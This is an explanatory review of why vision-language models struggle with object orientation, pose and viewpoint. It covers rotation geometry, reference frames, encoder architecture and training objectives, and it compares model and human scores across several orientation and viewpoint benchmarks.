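# Why vision-language models misjudge object pose, orientation and viewpoint: training data or architecture

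## What pose, orientation and viewpoint are, and how a vision-language model handles an image

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. Given a street photograph, a current VLM can usually name the car, the dog and the shop behind them. It does worse on questions of geometry, such as which way the car faces, how far the picture has been rotated, or whether the dog is on the driver's left. Researchers disagree about why. Some blame the training data, because few captions or questions in it depend on geometry. Others blame the architecture, especially the part that turns an image into numbers and the way the model records where each piece of the image was. A third group holds that the language part of the model receives the geometric information but doesn't use it.

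### Orientation and pose

An object's orientation is the direction in which it is turned. In a flat picture, one angle is enough to describe it. For example, an upright photograph rotated 30° clockwise has an in-plane orientation 30° from upright. These angles wrap around at 360°, so simple subtraction can give the wrong difference between angles on either side of 0°. Subtracting 1° from 359° gives 358°, but the two orientations are only 2° apart.

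An object's orientation in space is described by three angles, commonly heading (rotation about the vertical axis), pitch (nose up or down) and roll (leaning to one side). Pose combines orientation with position, which takes three more numbers, for a total of six. Some datasets also include the object's length, width and height, giving a box described by nine numbers. The Qwen team at Alibaba describes training data with boxes of this kind in its *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

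Comparing two orientations in space is less simple than subtracting three pairs of angles. The usual method writes each orientation as a rotation matrix R, a three-by-three table of numbers that turns the object from a standard stance into its actual one. The product R1ᵀR2 is then the single rotation that separates the two. Any rotation in space amounts to one turn by some angle θ about some axis, and its eigenvalues are 1, e^(iθ) and e^(−iθ). The trace of a matrix, the sum of its diagonal, equals the sum of its eigenvalues, here 1 + 2cos θ. Solving for θ, as *Gaussian Process Priors for View-Aware Inference* (2019) does, gives

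angle between R1 and R2 = arccos((trace(R1ᵀR2) − 1)/2)

Let R1 be a quarter turn about the vertical axis and R2 a quarter turn about the left–right axis. The rows of R1ᵀR2 are (0, 0, −1), (−1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The diagonal entries are all zero, so the trace is 0 and the angle between the two orientations is arccos(−1/2), or 120°. This angle always lies between 0° and 180°, and *Monocular Object Orientation Estimation using Riemannian Regression and Classification Networks* (2018) treats it as the natural measure of error in estimating an object's orientation from one photograph.

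### Reference frames

A viewpoint is the position and direction from which a scene is seen, whether by the camera or by someone imagined in the scene. Words like "left" and "in front" have a definite meaning only relative to a reference frame, a set of axes that the speaker chooses. The frame may belong to the viewer (egocentric), to an object (object-centred), or to another observer or the scene itself (allocentric).

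In a scene mapped from above, a viewer stands at (0,0) and looks along (0,1), with x increasing to the viewer's right and y increasing away from the viewer. A car at (0,5) faces the viewer, so its heading is (0,−1), and a dog stands at (2,5). For any heading (a, b), the right-hand direction is (b, −a), which is (1,0) for the viewer and (−1,0) for the car. The step from the car to the dog is (2,0). Multiplying its coordinates by the matching coordinates of each right-hand direction and adding the products gives 2 for the viewer and −2 for the car, where positive means right and negative means left. The dog is therefore to the right of the car from the viewer's viewpoint and to the left from the car's own, and both answers are correct.

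A woman at (−4,5) looks towards the car along (1,0). Her right-hand direction is (0,−1) and the sum is zero, so from her viewpoint the dog is behind the car, neither to its left nor to its right.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, built a test around almost the same scene, with a basketball in place of the dog. They note that English speakers who don't name a frame of reference tend to mean the viewer's. Even the viewer's frame is ambiguous when the reference object has no front of its own, as with a ball, because languages assign its axes differently. English reverses the front–back axis, so the nearer thing is "in front". Hausa keeps the speaker's axes unchanged, so the farther thing is in front. Tamil rotates the axes by 180°, which swaps left and right as well. A benchmark that doesn't state the frame can therefore mark a defensible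 answer wrong.

A model needs the car's heading to answer from the car's point of view, but not from the viewer's. If it gets the heading wrong by 180°, it will swap left and right even if it has both positions correct. If it gets the heading right, it still has to rotate the axes to match, and it can make a mistake there too. A wrong answer alone doesn't show which step failed.

### From image to answer

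*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the Vision Transformer, the design behind most current vision encoders. The model first cuts an image of height H and width W into N = HW/P² square patches, each P pixels on a side. With P = 16, a 256 by 256 pixel photograph of the car and the dog becomes 256 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector.

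The vision encoder then passes these vectors through a stack of transformer layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes every patch's vector with the others, using weights that depend on how well the vectors match. The encoder outputs one feature vector per patch, which now includes information about the patch's surroundings.

The connector then converts the encoder's vectors into inputs for the language model. In Qwen3-VL it is a small two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one, so 256 vectors would become 64. Qwen3-VL also feeds features from three levels of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how the converted vectors in Qwen2.5-VL, the previous model in the series, sit in the language model's context like the embedding of any word. The language model processes them along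 with the question and writes its answer piece by piece.

No step in this chain has to produce a coordinate or an angle. If the car's heading is preserved at all, it is encoded as a pattern across many vectors, and the language model has to convert that pattern into the word "left".

Developers usually load the encoder with pretrained weights and train only the connector from scratch, according to the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes the usual training rule, in which the model predicts the next piece of text and the scoring leaves out the image vectors. An example therefore rewards attention to orientation only if the orientation helps predict the text. The Qwen team first trained the connector alone on about 67 billion tokens (units of text or image) of captions, general visual knowledge and text in images, then trained all parts together on roughly two trillion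 more.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a chosen dataset. Researchers often use LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the existing weights and trains only a small set of added ones.

### What contrastive pretraining rewards

Many of those pretrained encoders come from contrastive pretraining, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) scaled up with a model called CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Each training step turns a batch of N images and their N captions into vectors, then raises the cosine similarity (how nearly two vectors point the same way) of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N false ones. The team had first tried to predict each caption word for word but dropped that because it was too slow.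 Matching whole captions to images was easier and produced useful encoders with much less computation.

The easier task also allows a shortcut. *What's left can't be right* (Hoehing, Rushe and Ventresque, 2023) gives the example of the caption "a tiger on the left side". If the batch contains only one tiger, the model can match the caption to its image using "tiger" and ignore "left". Similarly, training doesn't reward the model for recognising that a car faces the camera unless the batch also contains a similar car facing away, with a caption that mentions the difference. CLIP's large batches, of 32,768 image-caption pairs, make a second tiger more likely, but it helps only if its caption differs in the word that gives position or direction. Few captions contain such words. In COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, about one caption in 500 contains "left" or "right", and some annotators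 mean the viewer's left while others mean the left of the person pictured.

This argument shows that contrastive training need not teach orientation, but the encoder may still preserve it, since a vector can contain information that the matching task doesn't require. Matching images to captions does work poorly for orientation. In *V-CAPE* (2026), CLIP-style encoders sorted images into left, right and front views by comparing them with text descriptions. They scored 33 to 47 per cent and were heavily biased towards "front".

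### How a model keeps track of where a patch was

Attention alone does not account for the order of the patches, so shuffling them produces the same output vectors in shuffled order. Positional encoding adds information about position, and a VLM uses it in both the vision encoder and the language model.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues numbered the patches in reading order and added a learned vector for each number. These vectors start out with no information about rows and columns, so the encoder has to learn from data which patches are neighbours. Two-dimensional versions brought no significant gain on image classification, where layout matters less than it does for telling left from right.

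Most language models use rotary position embedding (RoPE). Before attention compares two vectors, RoPE splits each into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. Position then affects the comparison only through the difference between the two tokens' positions, which suits text well. *Circle-RoPE* (2025) notes that many influential VLMs number text and image tokens in the same one-dimensional sequence. The 64 vectors of the example form an eight-by-eight grid, numbered from 0 to 63, row by row. Vector 20 is therefore one position away from its right-hand neighbour, 21, but eight away from the vector directly below it, 28. Vectors 7 and 8 are consecutive even though they lie at opposite edges of the picture.

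Multimodal RoPE, which the Qwen team introduced with Qwen2-VL, replaces the single position count with separate counts for time, height and width. All patches of one image share the same time value. A patch differs from the one below it by one step in height and from the one to its right by one step in width. Words, which have no position in the image, get the same running number on all three axes (*Beyond Sequential Distance*, 2026). *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of two-dimensional coding among patches from that of the height and width offsets between words and patches. The coding among patches helped with locating fine details, but the offsets between words and patches added little and sometimes did harm.

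Even when patches are numbered in a single sequence, a model can learn how the rows line up if every image has the same width. In images eight patches wide, for example, a gap of eight always means one row down. When widths vary, the same gap means different things in different images. Either way, positional encoding marks only where a patch was in the image. A model can use it to place the dog to the right of the car, but has to work out the car's heading from the content of the patches.

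### Probes

Researchers test whether an encoder's vectors contain the heading by training a probe, a small model that predicts one property from another model's frozen vectors. For one test in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) pasted a round cut-out of a dog onto a beach photograph, rotated the cut-out in steps of one degree and fed all 360 versions to LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM with a CLIP encoder. The encoder gives 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers for each image, nearly 590,000 values. They fitted two linear regressions on 80 per cent of the images to predict the sine and cosine of the angle, which avoids the jump between 359° and 0°. The average error on the remaining images was below three degrees across all their image sets.

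A good probe score means that the information is present and that a simple rule can extract it. It does not show whether the language model applies such a rule. The score also depends on what the probe was trained on. Each probe here was trained on one scene at many angles, which makes the test easier than determining the heading of an unfamiliar car in an unfamiliar street.

### Architecture, training data and objective

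Architecture means the parts of a model and how they connect: the patch size, the encoder layers, the connector and the positional encoding. Training data means every image, caption, question, answer and label that shaped the weights at any stage of training. The training objective, the rule that scores the model's output during training, belongs to neither category alone.

Papers classify the encoder's training objective differently. *Spatial Reasoning Is Not a Free Lunch* (Alam, Murali and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the "architectural choices". *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) lists it separately from the data, as a cause that other researchers have proposed, and presents its own study of training data as a complement to that work. But the usual remedy for a contrastive objective that is too easy is to add near-miss examples to the batch, which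 is a change to the data. Hoehing and colleagues did this with synthetic pictures, putting an image of A to the left of B in the same batch as one of B to the left of A. They kept the contrastive objective, but now only the order of the objects could identify the correct match, and the retrained CLIP also got better at left and right in natural photographs.

SigLIP 2, the encoder family that Qwen3-VL builds on, shows how changing a model's training objective can also change its training data. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) kept the architecture of the original SigLIP so that users could swap in the new weights. They changed the objective, adding, among other things, captioning and the prediction of a box around the region that a phrase describes. Training the model to predict boxes required new labels, which an automatic detector supplied.

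The data used to pretrain an encoder therefore affects any VLM that uses it. SigLIP 2 was trained on a collection of ten billion images, and CLIP on 400 million. Alam and colleagues put different encoders into the same VLM, LLaVA-1.5, and trained every version on the same LLaVA datasets. This controls for the VLM's training data, but not for the data each encoder was pretrained on.

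## How well models judge which way an object faces

Benchmarks of spatial reasoning mostly test whether models can tell where things are, with a few questions about which way they face. *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) introduces DORI, a benchmark that tests only orientation. It has 33,656 multiple-choice questions on 13,652 images, which come from 14 existing collections and show objects in 67 categories. About 37 per cent of the images are real-world and the rest are computer-generated. The best average among the 24 VLMs tested was 54.2 per cent on questions that need a rough judgement of orientation and 45.0 per cent on questions that need a precise one. Random answers would average 25.7 and 16.5 per cent, respectively.

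### DORI task by task

DORI covers four dimensions of orientation, which the team drew from research on human spatial cognition. Frontal alignment is how an object's front sits relative to the camera. Rotational transformation is a turn that an object has made or would need to make to face the camera. Relative orientation compares an object with a second object, or with itself in a second image. Canonical orientation is whether a picture is the normal way up. These dimensions give seven tasks, each with a coarse question about categories and a granular question about amounts. The table shows the scores of InternVL-30B, one of the better open models, and the chance level on the granular questions.

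| Task | Coarse question | Score (%) | Granular question | Score (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| View parallelism | Does the object face the camera or away from it? | 72.1 | How many degrees is its front from parallel to the camera plane? | 33.9 | 25.5 |
| Directional facing | Does it face towards, away, left or right? | 46.6 | In which precise direction? | 50.0 | 19.8 |
| Single-axis rotation | Which is the shorter way to turn it towards the camera? | 17.4 | How many degrees clockwise would that take? | 17.7 | 17.4 |
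| Compound rotation | What kind of rotation separates two images? | 33.3 | By what angles did the object turn? | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Two objects | Do A and B face each other? | 19.3 | How far must B turn to face A? | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Two images | Has the object rotated? | 90.1 | By how many degrees clockwise? | 35.0 | 20.3 |
| Canonical orientation | Is the picture the right way up? | 8.3 | What would restore it? | 22.2 | 16.0 |

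On three of the seven granular tasks, this model does no better than chance. All three involve working out a turn or comparing two objects from the objects' own positions. Newer closed models are much better at judging which way an object faces, but they are also weak at relating two objects. Gemini 3 Flash (preview version) scored 63.0 per cent on the precise direction an object faces and 8.0 per cent on how far one object must turn to face another. GPT-5-mini scored 60.0 and 10.5 per cent on the same tasks. Across all models, Tasnim and colleagues report that scores fall by 30 per cent from static pose to rotation tasks, and by 25 per cent on questions that need a reference frame other than the camera's.

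On the canonical task, random answers to the coarse question would score 34.8 per cent, but InternVL-30B scored 8.3 and the closed models between 5 and 22. The models must have preferred a wrong answer, because guessing wouldn't produce scores that far below chance. Calling nearly every picture upright would have this effect, since the team made many of the test images by flipping or rotating ordinary photographs.

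Models did better on people and animals than on furniture and containers, and better on computer-generated images than on photographs. A face makes it easy to tell which side is the front, and the team suspects that the models rely on such clues more than on geometry.

GPT-4o's average of 45.0 per cent on granular questions, one of the headline figures, looks doubtful. It scored 35.5 for directional facing, 34.0 for single-axis rotation and 13.5 for two objects. To average 45.0 over seven tasks it would need about 58 on the other four, and one of those is compound rotation, where most models score below 16. GPT-5-mini's 42.9 per cent is probably a safer figure for the best granular result. GPT-4o's coarse average of 19.0 per cent, the lowest of any closed model, may also be wrong, because it equals the model's score on the canonical task alone. The team cites this low rank as evidence that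 a model can do well on general spatial benchmarks and fail on orientation, and that argument is weaker if the 19.0 is a mistake.

Fourteen experts answered 700 DORI questions and scored up to 92 per cent, but these questions had only three options: the right answer, "Cannot be determined" and one random wrong answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 68.2 per cent on the granular questions in this easier format and 33.0 per cent in the standard one. When both answer in the easier format, the gap between people and the model is roughly 20 points, about half the difference between the 92 and 54.2 per cent figures.

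### Tests of a single skill

DORI's questions combine several abilities. Some other tests reduce the problem to one simple judgement, and models still fail them in consistent ways.

An optotype is a symbol on an eye chart. The "tumbling E" is an optotype for people who can't read Roman letters. The E is repeated across the chart, pointing left, right, up or down, and the patient gives each direction. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) uploaded six such charts and a control chart of ordinary letters to the consumer chat versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini. On four of the charts, all 61 letters pointed the same way. Without extended reasoning, GPT got 97.0 per cent of the letters right, Claude 76.3, Grok 64.1 and Gemini 43.0. With extended reasoning, Grok rose to 96.6 and Gemini to 64.4, Claude barely changed at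 78.9, and GPT fell to 93.3.

When wrong, each model favoured one answer. Grok and Gemini mostly answered "right", and Claude mostly answered "down". Without extended reasoning, Claude scored 100 per cent on the chart of downward letters and zero on the chart of upward ones. Yet it scored 98.7 per cent on the charts that mixed directions. Unless those charts contained hardly any upward letters, Claude could tell an upward E from a downward one when both were on the page, so poor perception alone is unlikely to explain its zero on the upward chart.

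Wasif and colleagues count 50,420 judgements, but on the uniform charts the models nearly always gave all 61 letters the same label, so each of these charts is closer to one judgement than to 61. The percentages are therefore based on about 920 trials, and the study's narrow error margins overstate their precision.

In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can tell if a whole photograph has been rotated by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° counter-clockwise. They removed pictures that look much the same in several orientations, such as a tabletop seen from above, and cropped the rest to squares so that the frame's shape would not reveal the rotation. The table shows the share of correct answers on the harder set of 50 photographs when models were not asked to reason first.

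| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| o3 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The human score comes from three evaluators, whose answers also decided which borderline pictures stayed in the set. This could have raised the score slightly, though they rejected only two pictures.

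Models recognise an upright picture, and the stronger ones recognise an upside-down picture, but they mix up the two sideways positions. When Niu and colleagues asked only whether a picture was turned clockwise or counter-clockwise, GPT-4o answered "counter-clockwise" for 248 of the 300 pictures turned counter-clockwise and 259 of the 300 turned clockwise, so its answer hardly depended on the picture. GPT-5 did much better on this question, but when it had to choose among all four positions, it also confused sideways pictures with upright or upside-down ones.

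Captions, depth maps and outlines of the objects gave no consistent improvement. Voting across rotated copies of each picture, which uses the models' one reliable skill, helped more. The researchers rotated each picture by a further 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, asked GPT-4o how far each version was rotated, subtracted the added rotation from each answer and took a majority vote. GPT-4o then scored between 0.80 and 0.88 at every angle. The method needs four calls per picture and works only if the possible angles are known in advance.

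Kong, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *LRR-Bench*, tested heading direction with screenshots from the game Minecraft. The model answers a yes-or-no question about which way a sheep is heading. The published score scales linearly with accuracy, from 0 for guessing (50% accuracy) to 100 for a perfect result. Ten human volunteers scored 100. The models, most of them from the generation of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, scored between 0 and 13.

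A score of 13 means that 56.5 per cent of the answers were right. Random guessing on 200 questions would do at least that well about one time in 25. The study contains nearly a hundred results for this task, from 24 models with two prompts and two versions of the scene, so guessing alone could produce a few scores that high. None of the results is good evidence that a model could tell which way the sheep was facing. Models identified Minecraft objects almost perfectly in a control test, so recognition wasn't the obstacle. The question's wording may have been, because it called the sheep a "red block with a white head".

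### Answers in degrees

A model's errors are easier to interpret when it has to give an angle. For their benchmark, OR-Bench, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026, *Rotated, but How Far?*) used photographs of 73 products on a turntable, taken every 5°, so the true angle between any two views is known exactly. The model gets two views and answers questions about the rotation between them.

GPT-5.4, the strongest of the 12 models overall, was right 97.9 per cent of the time about whether the object had turned. When asked whether the turn was small (under 60°), medium or large, it was right 53.1 per cent of the time, compared with 88.9 per cent for people and 33.3 per cent for guessing. When asked whether the turn was below, equal to or above 90°, it scored 40.3 per cent, compared with 93.3 per cent for people. It scored 34.6 per cent when choosing the exact angle from nine options. Even people scored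 only 56.5 per cent on that question, but their errors tended to be small, such as confusing 30° with 45°.

Most of the other models weren't estimating the angle at all. In three open models that Wang and colleagues examined closely, between 91.8 and 99.6 per cent of the answers were 0°, 90° or 180°, although these made up only a third of the true angles. These models identified every 0° case correctly but were right on at most 2.5 per cent of cases with one of the other six angles. The nine angles occur equally often, so a rule that answers 0° when the two views match and 90° otherwise would score two ninths, or 22.2 per cent. Four of the 12 models scored exactly that.

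*Object-Uni* (2026) tests all three angles of an object's orientation. The researchers gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro a full image with a box around each object and asked for the object's heading relative to the camera, the camera's elevation relative to the object, and the object's tilt in the picture. They also tested Orient Anything V2, a specialist model that predicts orientation from a cropped image, and their own model, which has extra parts for predicting angles. The table gives the mean error in heading, in degrees. The street scenes come from two driving datasets, ImageNet3D covers many kinds of object, and Objectron contains videos of everyday objects.

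| Test images | Random | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Orient Anything V2 | Object-Uni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes, one object | 86.2 | 73.4 | 69.3 | 29.9 | 22.9 |
| Street scenes, several | 90.2 | 82.9 | 48.4 | 54.9 | 28.1 |
| ImageNet3D, one object | 87.5 | 50.0 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 24.1 |
| ImageNet3D, several | 90.4 | 55.4 | 55.0 | 34.4 | 33.8 |
| Objectron, one object | 91.7 | 49.5 | 50.0 | 30.3 | 22.7 |
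| Objectron, several | 90.1 | 69.4 | 68.5 | 32.6 | 25.9 |

The general models beat random guessing, but by less than 20° in some of the street scenes. Specialist training usually cuts the error to around 30°, so the images evidently contain enough information for a much better answer. *Object-Uni*'s own figures somewhat overstate its accuracy, because its training images came from the same collections as the test images.

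Both general models did far better on the other two angles in the street scenes, with mean errors of about 3° or less in elevation and under 1° in tilt. This is mostly because cars stand on their wheels and the cameras are level, so a model that always answered "level and upright" would do about as well. On the Objectron images with several objects, which people filmed from many angles, GPT-4o's errors rose to 45° in elevation and 23° in tilt, and Gemini's rose to 18° and 35°.

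A mean error can also hide how the errors are spread. A model that gets the heading exactly right half the time and back to front the other half has a mean error of 90°, the same as random guessing. Gemini's mean error was about 50° on both the street scenes with several objects and the single Objectron objects. The paper also reports the share of answers within a given error limit, averaged over all limits up to 5°. This average was 24 per cent on the street scenes but only 5 per cent on the Objectron images, so at least 24 per cent of the street-scene answers were within 5° of the truth. Gemini seems to have been either almost right or badly wrong about many of the cars, perhaps because so many of them point straight along the road.

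The *Object-Uni* dataset also records each object's position and size, but the comparison with general models covers only the three orientation angles, not the three position coordinates that a full pose also includes.

### Where newer models stand

All these scores predate Gemini 4, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The most recent model named in any of the tests is GPT-5.4, from March 2026, in OR-Bench. The most recent models are Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini in DORI, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in RotBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Object-Uni*, and GPT-4o in LRR-Bench. The optotype study, from July 2026, names its models only by family.

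Earlier generations of models improved unevenly. On DORI's question about the precise direction an object faces, Google's score rose from 33.5 per cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 63.0 with Gemini 3 Flash, and OpenAI's rose from 35.5 with GPT-4o to 60.0 with GPT-5-mini. On its question about turning one object to face another, Google's score fell from 17.0 to 8.0 and OpenAI's from 13.5 to 10.5. In OR-Bench, GPT-5.4 beat GPT-4o by 11 points on small, medium or large turns but by only 2.4 points on whether a turn exceeds 90°. The newest models may well have improved again at judging which way an object faces, but the older scores give no basis for predicting how well they judge relations between two objects.

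Open models scored lower. The best open averages in DORI's main comparison were 44.3 per cent on coarse questions, from Qwen3-8B, and 36.9 per cent on granular ones, from Qwen3-32B. Models designed for robots did no better than general ones. On DORI's granular questions, the 13-billion-parameter RoboPoint averaged 15.3 per cent and Magma-8B averaged 16.4 per cent, both just below chance. Across OR-Bench's eight tasks, Cosmos-Reason1-7B, a model for reasoning about the physical world, averaged 37.1 per cent, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 42.3 per cent. GPT-5.4 averaged 54.4 per cent and people averaged 81.8 per cent.

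### What the scores can hide

Multiple-choice scoring doesn't measure how far off a wrong answer is. Tasnim and colleagues criticise EgoOrientBench, an earlier benchmark of facing directions, because it penalises a 10° error as heavily as a 170° one. DORI's granular questions reduce this problem but don't remove it. One question is how far a chair must turn to face the camera, with options of 0°, 45°, 90°, 135° and 180°. If the correct answer is 180°, a model that chooses 135° gets the same score as one that chooses 0°.

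Multiple-choice scoring can also give a model credit for wrong reasoning. On one question of this type, DORI marked GPT-4o correct for choosing the letter for 180°, although the model's explanation said that the chair had no clear front and that the answer was therefore "Cannot be determined", which was a different option.

Removing the answer options lowers scores for both people and models. *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,400 questions about cluttered real-world images, first with four options and then with none. GPT-5-mini's overall score fell from 54.3 to 40.9 per cent, and people's fell from 87.6 to 64.9. On the 202 orientation questions with options, GPT-5-mini scored 60.4 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.5, compared with 25 for guessing. These scores are well above those in most of the tests described earlier, which shows how much the reported size of the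 weakness depends on the choice of questions.

Some symmetric objects have no identifiable front. A plain round vase, for example, looks the same from every side, so a picture can't show which way it faces. OR-Bench dropped 27 of its first 100 objects for this reason, and *Object-Uni* left out categories without a clear front. DORI keeps such objects and makes "Cannot be determined" the right answer for them, so a model can lose marks by declining to answer too often as well as by misjudging a direction.

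Prompt wording also changes the results, sometimes for the worse. DORI's prompts mark the object with a box, define the terms, list steps and give examples. Without this structure, LLaVA-1.6-13B fell almost to zero on several tasks, while Mantis-Idefics-8B more than doubled its score on the coarse compound-rotation question. In RotBench, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4.1's score from 0.63 to 0.88 on pictures turned 90° but cut it from 0.19 to 0.03 on pictures turned 270°. The prompt mostly changed which of the two sideways answers the model gave more often.

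In the optotype study, giving the models a rule for working out which way an E faces raised Grok's score by 25 points without extended reasoning and lowered Claude's by 8. But when the researchers used Claude through its API instead of the chat app, it scored 98.6 per cent with the rule and 50.1 per cent without it. Scores therefore depend on the prompt and the means of access as well as the model.

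Some answers don't depend on the image. When the OR-Bench team removed the pictures, the three open models still answered 0°, 90° or 180° at least 97.5 per cent of the time. The pictures did raise accuracy from the chance level of 11.1 per cent to between 22 and 25 per cent, but almost all of the gain came from recognising when nothing had turned. These models would have scored highly on a benchmark where most of the correct answers were 0°, 90° or 180°, because their language habits favour those angles.

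A low score can also be misleading about how well a model perceives an image. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed models an image of a short string of characters and asked what it would read after a 180° turn, as 66 becomes 99. Most of the nine models could read both the original and the turned image more than 89 per cent of the time, but none predicted the turned string from the original in more than 6.14 per cent of cases. When the team gave the models the strings as plain text instead of images, they still had far more trouble predicting the turned string than reading it.

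## How well models judge a scene from another viewpoint

When a viewer moves through a room, objects hide one another, show different sides and switch between left and right, whereas turning a string upside down changes only how it sits on the page. A VLM may have to say what a person in the picture sees, whether several photographs show the same scene, or how the camera moved between two shots. Models do badly at much of this, although the best model now matches people on one task with apartment photographs.

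### Answering for someone in the picture

Psychologists divide visual perspective taking into two levels. Level 1 is knowing whether another person can see something, and level 2 is knowing where it lies from that person's position. *Beyond Recognition* (Góral, Ziarko and colleagues, 2025) tested both with 144 photographs of a LEGO figure facing either towards or away from a single object. Most of the nine models named and counted the items almost perfectly. The table shows the percentage scores of four of the models on the spatial questions. The last row, calculated from the published answer key, is the best score a model could get by giving the same answer every time.

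| | Compass direction from figure to object | Direction the figure faces | Does the figure see the object? | Where is it from the figure's viewpoint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.6 | 72.9 | 87.5 | 59.0 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 95.8 | 64.6 | 59.0 | 39.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.9 | 55.6 | 56.2 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.5 | 47.2 | 54.2 | 36.8 |
| Same answer every time | 35.4 | 42.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

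The level 2 question is easier than it looks because the figure always faced towards the object or away from it. Every correct answer therefore included "front" or "back", and always answering "front" would have been right half the time. Only GPT-4o scored higher than that. When the object was behind the figure, the other models often said it was to the figure's left or right.

If a model identifies that the object is north of the figure and that the figure faces north, it should be able to infer that the figure sees the object. Góral and colleagues added the figure's true direction to the prompt for the level 1 question. Scores barely improved, so misjudging that direction can't explain most of the errors.

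When asked which way the figure faced, GPT-4-Turbo answered only "east" or "south", and more often "east". It still answered "east" for 27 of 36 pictures after the team printed N, E, S and W on them. It also answered "east" for all eight photographs of a real person.

A model may also answer in the wrong reference frame. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024) tested nine VLMs on COMFORT, the test with the car and the basketball. When the question didn't specify a frame, the models tended to follow the English convention, which uses the viewer's left and right. They adapted poorly when the prompt named another frame, and they carried English habits into their answers in other languages.

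In *SPINBENCH*, Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues (2026) found a stronger version of this among 43 VLMs. One of their tasks shows a face before and after a turn, and the model has to say whether the person turned left or right. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly about 97 per cent of the time when "left" meant the viewer's left, but only 17 per cent of the time when it meant the person's own left. Because 17 per cent is far below the 50 per cent expected by chance, the model evidently detected the turn but kept describing it from the camera's side. GPT-5 was more balanced, at 81 and 78 per cent.

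Humans, by contrast, scored higher in the person's own frame (about 81 per cent) than in the viewer's (63 per cent), where Gemini scored 97 per cent. But models do not always do better in the viewer's frame. When the task was to choose the photograph showing a face from the left, Gemini did better than chance when "left" meant the person's own left and far worse than chance when it meant the viewer's. This may be because captions normally use "left profile" to mean the person's own left.

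### Matching several views of one scene

*Same Space or Not* (SSoN; Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell a change of viewpoint from a change in the scene. Each of its 1,000 questions has four pictures of a computer-generated room. Three show the room unchanged from different positions, and the fourth shows it after a single edit. The model must pick the edited picture and explain what is wrong with it. In one example, a basketball appears in two pictures but not in the other two. One of the pictures without the ball doesn't include the spot where it should be, so it is consistent with the pictures that show the ball. The other shows that spot empty, so it is the correct answer.

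Ten people answered 100 questions each and were right 83.3 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Astra Pro, the strongest of six VLMs, scored 39.7 per cent. The other five scored between 14.3 and 24.2 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The results depend heavily on the type of edit.

| Edit | Questions | GPT-6 Astra Pro (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects swap places | 101 | 92.1 | 97.0 |
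| An object's identity or appearance changes | 101 | 83.2 | 97.0 |
| The whole room becomes its mirror image | 101 | 64.4 | 95.1 |
| An object disappears | 101 | 61.4 | 98.0 |
| An object moves | 250 | 27.2 | 71.6 |
| An object turns by 30° to 90° | 346 | 7.2 | 76.0 |

Moved and turned objects, the two hardest of the six edits, make up 60 per cent of the questions, which lowers the overall score. If all six edits counted equally, GPT-6 Astra Pro would score about 56 per cent and people about 89, which is still a large gap.

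The score of 7.2 per cent for turned objects is well below chance, partly because of the test's design. In an early trial with five VLMs, Cao and colleagues found that models tended to choose an unchanged view if it looked different from the others. They then deliberately included such views as distractors throughout the test. When they replaced these distractors with a clear frontal view in 100 trial questions, GPT-6 Astra Pro reached 100 per cent on swapped and missing objects and rose from below 30 to above 60 per cent on moved ones. The models can therefore recognise many of the edits when they have a good view for comparison, but they struggle to decide which of several differences isn't due to the change in camera position.

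Visual similarity doesn't help identify the edited picture. In a test of 17 vision encoders, including CLIP models, each encoder's answer was the picture whose vector was least similar to the other three. Accuracy ranged from 16.9 to 21.7 per cent overall and was at most 9.9 per cent on swapped objects.

Some correct choices were also lucky guesses. Human reviewers checked the explanations for all 1,368 correct answers from the six models and found that 404 lacked valid support. Gemini 3.5 Flash picked the right picture for 33 of the 346 turned objects, more than any other model, but gave a sound reason for only four. GPT-6 Astra Pro got 25 right and gave a sound reason for 18.

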